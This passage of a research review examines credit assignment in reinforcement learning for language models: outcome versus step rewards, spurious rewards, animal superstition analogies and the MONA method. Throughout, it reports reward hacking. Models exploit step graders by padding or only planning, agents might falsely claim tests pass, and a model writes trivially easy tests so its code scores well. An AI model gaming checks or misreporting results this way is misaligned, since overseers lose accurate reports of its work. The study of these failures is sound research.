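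The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. If a base model reasons soundly about a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has only about a 10% chance of doing so at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training then made that reasoning common, the model would appear to have gained a new ability, because pass@k can't distinguish a new ability from one that was extremely rare.

Other studies conflict with Yue and colleagues even on ordinary pass@k. Wen and colleagues cite one that found improvements at up to 1,024 attempts, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

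### When a right answer rewards bad reasoning

Wen and colleagues offer a simple argument for why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Suppose that sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α, flawed reasoning does so with probability β, and a share p of attempts are sound. The average score is then pα + (1 − p)β. Subtracting this baseline gives the average credit for each kind of attempt:

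sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)

flawed reasoning: −p(α − β)

GRPO also divides both by the standard deviation, which doesn't change their signs. As long as α is larger than β, training favors sound reasoning on average.

Suppose 40% of attempts are sound, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.3. The average score is then 0.54, so sound attempts receive an average credit of +0.36 and flawed ones −0.24. But a third of the right answers come from flawed reasoning, and each receives as much credit as a right answer from sound reasoning.

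The average also obscures differences between kinds of flawed reasoning. If one faulty shortcut gives the right answer 80% of the time, its average credit is 0.8 − 0.54 = +0.26, so training strengthens it along with sound reasoning. A perfect critic would also give the shortcut positive credit, because it raises the chance of success. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training may reinforce bad reasoning when a bias from pretraining happens to produce right answers.

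In their own DAPO run, the share of right answers that had sound reasoning began to rise almost immediately and kept rising. After about 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flaws. Outcome rewards can do little to correct flaws at that stage, because a group in which every answer is right provides no training signal.

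### Random rewards that raised scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed that a model's score can rise even if the reward contains no information about correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several kinds of reward and tested it on 500 problems from MATH. Shao and colleagues reported these gains:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
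|---|---|
| The right answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| An incorrect answer | +24.1 |
| Nothing, because rewards were random | +21.4 |
| Correct formatting | +13.8 |

Uniform credit can't explain the gain from random rewards. If the reward R is unrelated to the answer, the average update is

E[(R − b) ∇log π] = E[R − b] × E[∇log π] = 0

because the second factor is always zero. Something else must have changed the model, and researchers disagree about what it was.

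Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how far training can change a token's probability before its updates stop. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction and the model writes a token with probability 0.9. Clipping stops decreases at 0.72 but never stops an increase, because the upper limit is 1.08 and no probability can exceed 1. Random updates therefore tend to make common behaviors more common. Qwen2.5-Math often writes code as part of its reasoning without running it, and training with uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with such code from 65% to over 90%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation, arguing that the clipping bias is too small to provide a learning signal and mainly affects how varied the model's output is.

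Outcome-only reward may also amplify memorization. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the test problems when given the first 60% of each one, compared with only 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. These figures come from experiments in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which found that only correct rewards gave steady gains on a clean set of problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes layers through which uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers.

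Some of the gain may not have required training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the same group, reports that a meaningless prompt improved the untrained model's score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also criticize several reinforcement-learning papers, including the group's original paper, for starting scores that differ from official or standardized ones. A starting score that is too low exaggerates the gain from training.

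The effect also depends on the model. Random rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2, and even for Qwen most of the gain disappeared on the 2025 AIME. *Checking the Checkers* describes the cause as unsettled because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

Comparing real rewards with random ones is important for credit assignment because a higher score after training doesn't by itself show that the reward reinforced the useful steps. In the table, real rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, 7.7 more than random rewards did, so the full gain overstates how much the model learned from knowing which answers were right.

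### Where the side effects come from

Longer answers have several causes. One is GRPO's division by length, discussed under position one. A length limit also has an effect, because an answer that is cut off usually earns no reward. Wen and colleagues suggest a third cause, that long attempts succeed more often because they break a problem into smaller steps. If so, any accurate credit scheme would favor long attempts.

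Pure padding, meaning sentences that have no effect on success, receives zero credit on average, so outcome reward neither encourages nor removes it. Uniform credit still makes padding more likely after some answers and less likely after others, and this noise can let it spread by chance. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, training the 8-billion-parameter model on only the uncertain tokens made its answers 37% longer on average but raised accuracy by just half a point, so much of the extra text was probably unnecessary.

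DeepSeek attributes R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese to pretraining on both languages. The answer checker didn't penalize mixing, so DeepSeek tested an added reward in a smaller model for the share of words in the intended language. Mixing got worse during training without this reward, but with it the model kept to one language and did about as well at mathematics and slightly worse at programming. If mixing helped a little with programming, giving each step credit for its contribution to success would reward mixing too. If mixing made no difference, its increase may have been drift, which the noise from giving every step the same credit could have made worse. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

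Reasoning also becomes hard to read because the reward doesn't depend on whether anyone can follow it. Qwen's unexplained guesses in Countdown are consistent with this. Assigning credit for success more precisely would not make the reasoning clearer, since a cryptic step can help the model as much as a clear one.

Outcome-only reward can reinforce faulty steps that lead to a right answer, partly because the reward depends only on the answer and partly because every step gets the same credit. Checking only the answer can't detect a lucky guess. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) found that a model could score 2.69% on a set of 7,500 MATH problems by answering "2" to everything. Problems with a limited range of possible answers, which are easier to guess, were concentrated among the easy ones. GRPO rewards a lucky guess most heavily when it is the only right answer in its group.

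Uniform credit can reward a mistake that the model later repairs, but over many attempts the mistake's credit averages out to a penalty. A shortcut that reliably fools the checker keeps its positive credit no matter how many attempts the trainer collects. Pretraining affects whether the model finds such a shortcut. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B didn't learn to exploit a flawed checker even after priming, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

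### How to isolate the effect of uniform credit

None of these studies changed only the way the trainer divided credit among steps. Even Yue and colleagues' comparison of six algorithms changed other parts of the training too. A cleaner experiment could use Countdown. New problems are easy to generate at random, so the model can't have memorized them, and a program can check each line of arithmetic as well as the answer, without needing a model to judge the reasoning.

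Researchers would train copies of the same base model in three ways:

1. Every token gets the outcome minus a baseline.
2. Each step gets the change it makes to the chance of success, measured from several hundred fresh continuations, as in VinePPO.
3. Every token gets the same credit, as in the first version, but the outcomes are random.

All three would use the same problems, number of attempts and generous length limit. The trainer would not divide by length or standard deviation, and would make only one update per batch, so clipping would never apply. Zhang shows that comparing continuations gives an unbiased estimate of a step's effect if the continuations start from the same state and use the same policy and checker. Zhang also recommends repeating identical branches to measure how much they vary by chance.

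The first two versions give the same model the same update on average and differ only in noise, as derived under position one. Any difference in behavior between them should therefore shrink as the model writes more answers per question, for example 16, then 64, then 256.

| Where a behavior increases | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Mainly in the first version, and less so with more answers per question | Noise from uniform credit |
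| Equally in the first two, but not with random outcomes | It raises the chance of passing the check |
| With random outcomes too | Drift or some other part of the update |
| Only after researchers restore the length division or a tight limit | The length rule |
| Nowhere, because it was common from the start | Pretraining |

The experiment would need several runs of each version and at least two families of base model, since Qwen and Llama respond so differently. Researchers should report each behavior per attempt and per thousand tokens, so that longer answers aren't mistaken for more checking. Countdown answers are short enough to keep the compute needed for the continuations manageable. A follow-up on newly written competition problems could test whether the results hold for longer reasoning. Mathematicians would review the solutions without knowing which version wrote each one. The follow-up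 should also use larger models, because apart from DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the language models trained in the experiments described here had at most 32 billion parameters.

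## Do step-level signals train better reasoning models?

Step labels clearly help a model choose among finished solutions. Training is a harder test of these labels, because the model can learn to exploit whatever scores its steps. Since 2022, several teams have trained models with both outcome and step-level signals and compared the results.

### Similar answers, fewer reasoning errors

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on grade-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and had people check solutions with right answers for wrong steps. The last column gives the share of those solutions with at least one wrong step.

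| Training | Answer chosen by | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers, starting from a five-example prompt | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on outcomes | The same reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
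| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on step labels | The same reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two models gave about the same number of wrong answers, but the one trained only on outcomes made far more reasoning errors. In one case, it correctly worked out that a man uses 12 masks in two days, but wrote along the way that "there are 2 days in a day". Uesato and colleagues count imitation as process feedback because human solutions show the model every step. But imitation isn't step-level credit, since nobody scored the steps that the model itself wrote.

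The last two rows are a closer test, and they show no meaningful difference. The reward model trained on outcomes had apparently learned to judge steps anyway. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in other fields, because wrong steps in grade-school mathematics seldom lead to right answers.

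The tie is also imprecise. The model in the fourth row had faulty reasoning in 6.8% of its right answers if one rater was enough to identify an error, but 0% if both raters had to find it. The step labels covered only 1,560 solutions.

### Measuring progress with a different model

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, credit a step with the change it makes to the chance of success, as under position two. However, they measure that change for a separate model, called the *prover*, which takes over from that point. They train a *process advantage verifier* to predict the change, and then use its predictions in reinforcement learning:

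credit for a step = chance that the model being trained succeeds after it + α × change in the prover's chance of success

Here α sets the weight given to the prover. If the prover were the model being trained, the second term would add nothing new on average, because outcome rewards already credit each step with its advantage for that model. More accurate estimates could still reduce noise, which is how VinePPO benefited from using the same model.

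A different prover can make good and bad steps easier to tell apart. One way to build one is to let the original model try K times and keep the best attempt. If a single try succeeds with probability q, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. Suppose the model succeeds 30% of the time after a good step and 10% of the time after a poor one:

| Prover | Success after the good step | Success after the poor step | Gap |
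|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Best of 2 tries | 51% | 19% | 32 points |
| Best of 4 tries | 76% | 34% | 42 points |
| Best of 32 tries | 100% | 97% | 3 points |

A very strong prover can recover from almost any step, so it hardly distinguishes a good step from a bad one, and a very weak prover fails after both. When Setlur and colleagues used the verifier to guide a search for solutions, a prover that took the best of 4 tries worked better than one that took the best of 2 or 32.

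The prover must also roughly agree with the model about which steps are good, since a step that helps the prover may be useless to a model that can't build on it. The shaping theorem doesn't rule out this problem, because it applies to the sum of the prover's changes, while the method credits each step only with the change at that step.

Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Training with the verifier raised accuracy by over 7% more than training on outcomes alone (over 6% in the abstract), and reached the same accuracy about six times faster. The best prover for both models had 2 billion parameters. It soon became weaker than the models it was helping to train, but the gains continued.

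The verifier also seems to have reduced the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the 2-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes solved fewer problems than it had after ordinary fine-tuning. The model trained with the verifier stayed more than 7% ahead of the outcome-trained model. One likely reason is that the verifier can reward a promising step in an attempt that fails.

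These are some of the best results for step-level credit. But the sixfold figure measures speed only during reinforcement learning, so it excludes the work of sampling the many continuations that the verifier needs beforehand.

### Token rewards from right-or-wrong labels

PRIME needs neither step labels nor continuations. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, start with two copies of the language model. One copy, the reference, stays fixed, and the other becomes a scorer. Each token that the model in training writes gets the reward

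r = β log(probability under the scorer / probability under the reference)

where β is a scaling constant. If the scorer gives the token twice the probability that the reference does, the reward is about 0.69β. If it gives half the probability, the reward is −0.69β.

The scorer learns to predict whether the whole answer is right. Its prediction depends on the sum of the token rewards, so a high sum means the answer is probably right. A program marks each batch of answers, and the trainer updates the scorer on those marks. The trainer then uses both the token rewards and the marks to update the model.

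Cui and colleagues applied PRIME to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from worked solutions. Compared with outcome rewards alone, PRIME improved performance on hard mathematics problems by 6.9% and needed 2.5 times fewer samples. The reduction in computing power would be smaller, because training with PRIME also involves running and updating the scorer. Cui and colleagues found that updating the scorer during training was essential, because a fixed scorer becomes less reliable as the model's writing changes.

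It's less certain that PRIME gives credit to the right tokens. A right-or-wrong mark only determines what the token rewards should add up to, and many ways of dividing that total fit a single answer equally well. The scorer can narrow them down only by comparing many answers. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, the 2024 paper that introduced this kind of scorer, reports that adding step-level training data didn't improve results further. The test was to choose among finished solutions to competition problems, so step labels might still help when training a reasoning model.

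### How models game step scores

Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with its own reward plus all later rewards. Cheng and colleagues found that this made training collapse almost immediately when the rewards came from a process reward model they had trained on PRM800K, a large set of human labels for individual steps.

One of their training examples shows why. The model was rotating a complex number about a point and got the wrong answer. It spent three steps describing what it would do and six doing it. The table gives the score for each step and the resulting credit, before any baseline:

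| Step | Score | Credit from adding up scores | Credit under Cheng's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2, planning | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3, planning | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5, first wrong step | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

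The reward model correctly gave the wrong steps negative scores. But when the trainer added up the scores, the planning steps got large positive credit and most of the solving steps got negative credit. Even if the reward model judges every step correctly, a model trained this way can do best by planning and never attempting the problem, and the trained model learned to do that.

Under the strict version of Cheng's worst-step rule, every step up to the worst one gets the worst score, and every step after it gets 0. In practice, they use a softer version that multiplies each score by a weight before adding:

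weight of step i = e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σ e^(−rⱼ/T)

Here r is the score and T controls how strongly low scores dominate. In the example, every step now gets negative credit, with the largest penalty on the first wrong step. Extra good steps can't raise the total without limit, because the weights always add up to 1.

With this change, training on step scores alone matched training on outcomes in about 30% as many updates. The best result with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model came from adding a check of the final answer for about 10% of the data. That model averaged 53.3% over five mathematics benchmarks. Step scores therefore made training faster, but the best model still needed some correct answers to check against.

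The method gives up some precision to stay stable. The four sound steps before the first mistake also got negative credit, much as they would under uniform outcome credit. The method also didn't prevent every kind of gaming. Some models learned to put everything into one step or to write no steps at all, and Cheng and colleagues had to change the baseline to deal with the one-step answers.

Answer checkers can fail too. In some runs, the checker accepted long, highly repetitive answers as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

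Setlur and colleagues saw an extreme case of padding when they rewarded a model for a strong prover's chance of success rather than for the change in that chance. The model learned to only rephrase the question, because a strong prover is likely to succeed from a restated question.

A reward model that does well on a test of error detection therefore may not be useful in training. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that researchers should judge these models by how well other models learn from them. Its method trains the reward model to rank better steps above worse ones, which makes the exact score of each step less important.

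### Is outcome feedback harder to learn from in principle?

Zeyu Jia, Alexander Rakhlin and Tengyang Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that a learner that sees only the final result doesn't necessarily need far more data than one that sees step rewards. They consider a learner with a fixed set of recorded attempts. Under standard assumptions about what the data covers, learning from outcomes needs at most a polynomial factor more data than learning from step rewards. That factor may grow in proportion to the number of steps, or to its square or cube, but not exponentially.

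*Coverage* measures how well the data represents the behavior the learner might want to adopt. If a good policy takes a particular action in a particular state in 80% of attempts, and that pair appears in 20% of the attempts in the data, the ratio of the two frequencies is 4. The theorem requires this ratio to stay reasonably small for every state and action.

A learner can infer the value of steps from outcomes alone. Suppose a maze has two routes to a middle room, A and B, and two routes from there to the exit, X and Y. The learner sees only total scores: 5 for A then X, 8 for B then X, and 7 for A then Y. B must be worth 3 more than A, and Y must be worth 2 more than X, so B then Y should score 10. The learner can work out the best combination without having tried it because different attempts passed through the same room.

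Language models rarely meet this condition literally, because the state is all the text so far and two different openings never lead to the same state. Suppose a good solution needs the right choice at 20 points, and the model that wrote the data chose correctly half the time at each. In a maze where wrong turns rejoin the right path, the ratio could be as low as 2 at each point. When the state includes every earlier choice, the ratio for the complete solution is 2²⁰, or about a million. Learning from outcomes then has no useful guarantee, and the guarantee for step rewards is weak too.

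A model can do better than this if it learns to treat different texts as equivalent, such as two derivations that reach the same equation, but the theorem doesn't show that it will. Coverage also fails if the starting model never produces some necessary step. With agents, the log may also be missing something important, as in the server example under position four.

Even where the assumptions hold, a polynomial factor can be huge. A factor equal to the number of steps would mean 20,000 times as much data for a 20,000-token solution. The theorem is also about how much information the data contains, not whether GRPO or any other practical algorithm can extract it. Jia and colleagues conclude that if step supervision works better in practice, the algorithms are probably the reason. That fits Uesato's result, in which a reward model trained only on outcomes learned to judge steps, while training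 directly on final answers left many more reasoning errors.

### What changes with agents

Zhang, who surveyed 69 papers, puts typical agent attempts at 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. Zhang describes an "echo trap", in which agents trained with uniform credit settle into repeating the same actions. Zhang found many proposed remedies, but reports that researchers have tested current methods on attempts of only 5 to 30 turns. Real software-engineering agents often need 50 to 100 turns or more.

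Some methods save computation instead of raising accuracy. CARL trains an agent only on the actions it was uncertain about, much like training a reasoning model on only its uncertain tokens. CARL performed as well as training on every action, with 72% fewer gradient updates.

The survey also warns that critics, process reward models and language-model judges predict success but don't measure what a step caused. For example, coding agents that succeed often write that all tests pass. A critic could learn to raise its forecast whenever that sentence appears, and training would then reward the agent for writing it, whether or not the tests had passed.

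Agent training also shows how easy it is to misread a gain. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026), Wang and colleagues had an agent write a short assessment of its progress before each action. They first used the assessments only to guide the agent. In the full method, they also turned them into rewards of +0.1, 0 or −0.1. Each cell gives the success rate for GRPO alone, GRPO with written assessments, and GRPO with assessments and rewards:

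| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72.7 → 81.3 → 89.8% | 42.6 → 49.3 → 52.1% | 32.0 → 49.2 → 56.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 → 91.4 → 96.9% | 59.3 → 62.6 → 65.0% | 71.9 → 77.3 → 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.6 → 92.2 → 95.3% | 64.0 → 72.5 → 75.4% | 65.6 → 76.6 → 80.5% |

The full method beat GRPO by 12 percentage points on average. About two-thirds of that gain came from writing the assessments, and the rewards added the other four points. The smallest gain from the rewards, 0.8 points, may come from a single extra task solved, since all the ALFWorld and WebShop rates are consistent with 128 test tasks. However, the rewards helped in all nine comparisons, which would be unlikely if they had no effect.

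Those four points aren't evidence for step-level credit either. Wang and colleagues added up the rewards for each attempt, combined the sum with the outcome and gave every token in it the same credit. They also used the extra rewards at full strength for only 20 training steps, then phased them out. Ten positive assessments earned as much reward as completing the task, so leaving the rewards in place could have taught the agent to praise itself.

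*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) divides credit among an agent's actions. It adapts a scorer like PRIME's, but trains it on pairs of attempts to give the better attempt a higher total score. Pairs work even when one attempt is only partly better than the other, whereas PRIME needs outcomes that are either right or wrong.

Among the 2026 results, HCAPO's lead over GRPO remains good evidence that step-level credit helps agents. GiGPO did about as well with a very different method, so using some reasonable method to distinguish steps seems to matter more than which method is used.

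### More attempts or better credit?

A method that uses more computation per attempt should have to beat uniform credit with the same total computation. Zhang audited 42 of the survey's papers in full and found few that allow this comparison:

| What the paper reports | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with credit for the whole attempt | 40 |
| A test with the credit method removed or changed | 39 |
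| Fully equal models, data and budgets | 19 |
| A figure for the method's extra cost | 21 |
| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty at all | 21 |

In Zhang's audit of 42 papers, only one of the 15 on reasoning repeated its training runs, compared with nine of the 27 on agents. Zhang didn't choose the papers at random, and the audit's detailed files are not yet public. A missing figure doesn't mean a method fails, but gains of a few points from single runs deserve little confidence, particularly when the new method also used more computation.

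Zhang found no paper that systematically compares many attempts with uniform credit against fewer attempts with finer credit. Zhang guesses that finer credit becomes the better choice as attempts get longer. The guess is plausible for a learned critic, which can score a long attempt without generating more text.

It is more doubtful that VinePPO's continuations are worth the text they use. On a ten-step solution, they use about as much text as 45 extra attempts. Near a 50% success rate, VinePPO's credit for a step has a variance of about 0.056, while uniform credit from one attempt has a variance of about 0.25. Averaging uniform credit over five attempts that contain the same step reduces its variance to 0.05. So if a step appears in more than about one attempt in ten, generating more attempts would measure its effect more accurately for the same amount of text.

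For a 23,000-token solution, the continuations use as much text as 1,000 extra attempts, and the extra attempts would work as well for a step that appears in about one attempt in 200. Continuations would still be better for rarer steps, which are probably common in long and varied solutions. A fair test would give both methods the same amount of computation and compare them at several solution lengths.

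## Which intermediate behaviors each scheme reinforces

Two credit schemes can produce models that are equally accurate but tend to take different intermediate steps. Each scheme reinforces the steps it scores highly, which can include steps that did nothing useful. Psychologists studied this kind of error in animals long before anyone trained a language model.

### Skinner's superstitious pigeons

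For *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner used a clock to feed hungry pigeons every 15 seconds, whatever they did. Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly when counting instances. One bird turned counterclockwise two or three times between feedings, another kept pushing its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

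Skinner thought the habits began by accident. A bird happens to be turning when the food appears, so it turns more often, which makes it more likely to be turning when the next food appears. One bird learned to hop from side to side, and after the food stopped, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it quit. It started hopping again when the feedings resumed. After Skinner stopped and restarted the food a second time, the bird took up walking around the cage instead.

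On this account, food reinforces whatever the pigeon did just before it arrived, even if the food would have come anyway. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem, so a reward that every attempt earns can't reinforce superstitious behavior.

Outcome rewards can reinforce a useless behavior by chance when some attempts fail. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question, eight of them right, and a pointless phrase appears in eight of the 16. In about 7% of such groups, at least six of the eight answers with the phrase will be right by chance alone, and training will then make the phrase more likely. Over many questions, these chance effects tend to cancel out.

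### What the pigeons were probably doing

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated Skinner's experiment and recorded what the pigeons did in each second between feedings. Four pigeons got food regardless of what they did, every 12 seconds in one phase and at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds in another. Simmelhag watched the birds and pressed a button for each kind of behavior.

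With training, each bird settled into a routine. Soon after eating, it might turn in circles, flap its wings or peck the floor. Later in the interval, it switched to one behavior that continued until the food came. For all four birds, that behavior eventually became pecking the wall that held the feeder.

Accidental reward explains this routine poorly. The birds rarely circled or flapped right before food arrived. In the early sessions, three of the four birds mostly kept their heads in the feeder, so food arrived during this behavior more often than during any other. On Skinner's account, this behavior should have grown stronger, but the birds abruptly stopped it and began to peck. One bird switched in its eighth session, after not pecking in the first seven.

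The pecking also varied with the chance of food. The irregular schedule had no intervals between 13 and 21 seconds long, so a bird that had waited more than 13 seconds would get nothing until at least 21. Two birds pecked a little less at about that point. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that pecking, which is how pigeons eat, appears when they anticipate food. They didn't think Pavlovian conditioning was a complete explanation, partly because one bird kept its head in the feeder throughout the irregular schedule and started pecking only after they changed the schedule.

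Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, calls the result a direct contradiction of Skinner's account. It does contradict Skinner's account of the behavior just before food, but four birds are a small sample and other pigeons behaved differently. Timberlake and Lucas, in *The basis of superstitious behavior* (1985), saw no pecking. Their pigeons stepped from side to side, bumped the feeder wall with their breasts and swung their necks like pendulums. Much of this resembles what Skinner saw, so some of the behaviors he called superstitions were probably natural food-seeking movements.

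Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988) point out that both later studies also denied that the movements just after food were superstitious. Staddon and Simmelhag argued that these movements came too long before the next food, while Timberlake and Lucas considered circling part of how pigeons naturally feed. Accident may still help decide which movement a bird repeats, since Skinner's bird changed from hopping to walking on the same schedule.

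A learner that looks back from each reward, as in ANCCR, could also become superstitious. Suppose food comes every 12 seconds and a bird always pecks once, one second before it. Under Floeder and colleagues' rule, the memory constant T is a fifth of the interval, or 2.4 seconds. The peck's trace is about 0.66 when the food arrives and 0.20 on average. Subtracting the average gives a backward contingency of +0.46, even though pecking has no effect. This subtraction removes credit for behavior that occurs at random times, but behavior that the animal times to match the reward still gets credit.

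The pigeons are therefore a doubtful example of outcome credit. Skinner's description fits a language model better, because training with uniform credit strengthens everything that accompanied a better-than-average result.

### When a predictor of reward becomes a reward

Under TD learning, a cue that predicts reward becomes a conditioned reinforcer, like the dog trainer's click. A rat that can turn on a food-predicting light by pressing a lever will press more, even before any food arrives. If food never follows, the light gradually loses its value and stops reinforcing the press. Skinner noticed a related effect in pigeons, which often began turning, twisting or flapping their wings when a signal for food came on repeatedly. He attributed these movements to reinforcement by the signal itself.

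Animals can also treat an object that predicts food as if it were food. In 1961, Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner who trained animals commercially, described a raccoon that had learned to drop a coin into a box for food. When it had to deposit two coins, it rubbed them together and dipped them into the box without letting go. Pigs that had learned to carry large wooden coins to a "bank" began dropping them on the way and pushing them around with their snouts. These habits grew worse with training, even though they delayed the food.

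Pigeons do something similar with lights. Staddon and Simmelhag describe a 1968 experiment in which Brown and Jenkins lit a disk for a few seconds before giving pigeons food regardless of what they did. The birds began pecking the disk, usually within a hundred pairings of light and food. Williams and Williams then arranged for a peck to turn off the light and cancel the food, but the pigeons kept pecking.

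TD learning explains why a coin or a lit key becomes valuable, but it doesn't explain why the animals keep behaving in ways that lose them food. If future food loses 10% of its value each second, a raccoon that rubs its coins for ten seconds before depositing them cuts the food's value to about 35%. A pigeon that pecks the key gets no food. In both cases the TD error should discourage the behavior. The animals probably persist because they evolved a strong tendency to handle things that predict food the way they handle food.

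In 2011, Shelly Flagel and colleagues studied what dopamine contributes to this attraction. A lever slid into a rat's cage for eight seconds, and then a food pellet dropped into a cup, whether or not the rat had touched the lever. Some rats, called *sign-trackers*, approached the lever and gnawed it, while *goal-trackers* went to the cup and waited. Both kinds of rat learned about equally well that the lever predicted food. In sign-trackers, the dopamine response moved from the pellet to the lever, as TD learning predicts, but in goal-trackers it didn't. Blocking dopamine receptors prevented rats from learning to sign-track but not from learning to goal-track.

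Dopamine therefore seems to do more to make a cue attractive than to teach the rat that the cue predicts food. Terry Robinson and Flagel had already found that sign-trackers, the rats that approached the lever, would work harder than goal-trackers just to make it appear, so the lever was a stronger conditioned reinforcer for them. The goal-trackers are a problem for a simple TD account because they learned the prediction without the shift in dopamine that should accompany it.

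### Could a critic have the same effect on a language model?

In PPO, text that raises the critic's forecast can earn credit before the outcome is known, much as the light reinforced the rat's lever press. In Zhang's example, a coding agent earns credit for writing that all tests pass, whether or not they do. At λ = 1 this claim would get no credit on average, but at low λ it could keep getting undeserved credit until the critic learned that it no longer predicted success.

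The similarity holds only during training. The critic supplies credit while the model is learning, and developers don't need it to run the finished model. When someone uses a model whose weights are fixed, it receives no reward signal, and nothing it writes reinforces anything. A phrase that received credit in training survives only as a habit. Unlike a rat, which can learn new ways of turning on a light, the model can't learn new ways of producing the phrase. It would also keep the habit indefinitely, whereas Skinner's pigeon eventually stopped hopping.

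Whether critics produce habits like these remains to be tested. Neither Kazemnejad and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues checked whether the model came to favor phrases that merely predict success. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a model on solutions in which a harmless marker phrase appears mostly in right answers. They could then train copies with a low λ, with λ = 1 and with uniform credit, and count how often each copy wrote the marker after a mistake. If the marker spread mainly in the low-λ copies, the critic would be the likely cause.

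### MONA: approval without later outcomes

Process rewards reinforce any step that the grader scores highly, including errors that look convincing. A model can exploit this by padding its reasoning with unnecessary steps that score well. More worryingly, it could learn to take steps that look harmless to the grader but let it game the reward later.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) calls this *multi-step reward hacking*. By its definition, the high reward requires at least two steps, and none of them is enough alone. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by spotting the bad behavior and changing the reward, but that fails if nobody can recognize the behavior. The paper therefore proposes a method that doesn't depend on recognizing it.

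MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action a in situation s to maximize

reward now + expected later rewards

MONA leaves out the later rewards and chooses the action to maximize

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the *approval*, a human or model overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps the overseer expects to be useful.

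Approval in MONA resembles an advantage, but it comes from someone's judgment before the later results are known. MONA is designed to remove the incentive to follow some policies that would score higher, whereas the shaping rewards that Ng and colleagues proved safe leave the best policy unchanged.

Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, so a whole chain of thought and the action after it can be one step. MONA doesn't specify how to divide credit among the tokens within a step.

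### Three tests of MONA

In all three of their tests, Farquhar and colleagues used the same rewards for MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning. Only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote code to pass them. A language model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. The code earned a score based on the share of the model's own tests it passed. To leave room for improvement, the prompt described the model as a bad programmer.

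The model could cheat by writing tests that were correct but too easy. In an invented example, a problem asks for a function that detects prime numbers. If none of the ten tests uses a prime, code that always returns "false" passes them all. Suppose the code would pass only 60% of a more varied set:

| Tests the model writes | Score for tests | Later score for code | Credit for tests, ordinary training | Credit for tests, MONA |
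|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten easy ones | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ten varied ones | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1 |

Ordinary training favors easy tests because they lead to a higher score later, while MONA neither favors nor penalizes them.

In the real experiment, Farquhar and colleagues ran ordinary training and MONA ten times each. The ordinarily trained model wrote easy tests, such as sets in which every correct output was the same, and its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model earned a lower training reward but wrote better code. Both models tried the cheating strategy during training, but only the ordinary one learned it.

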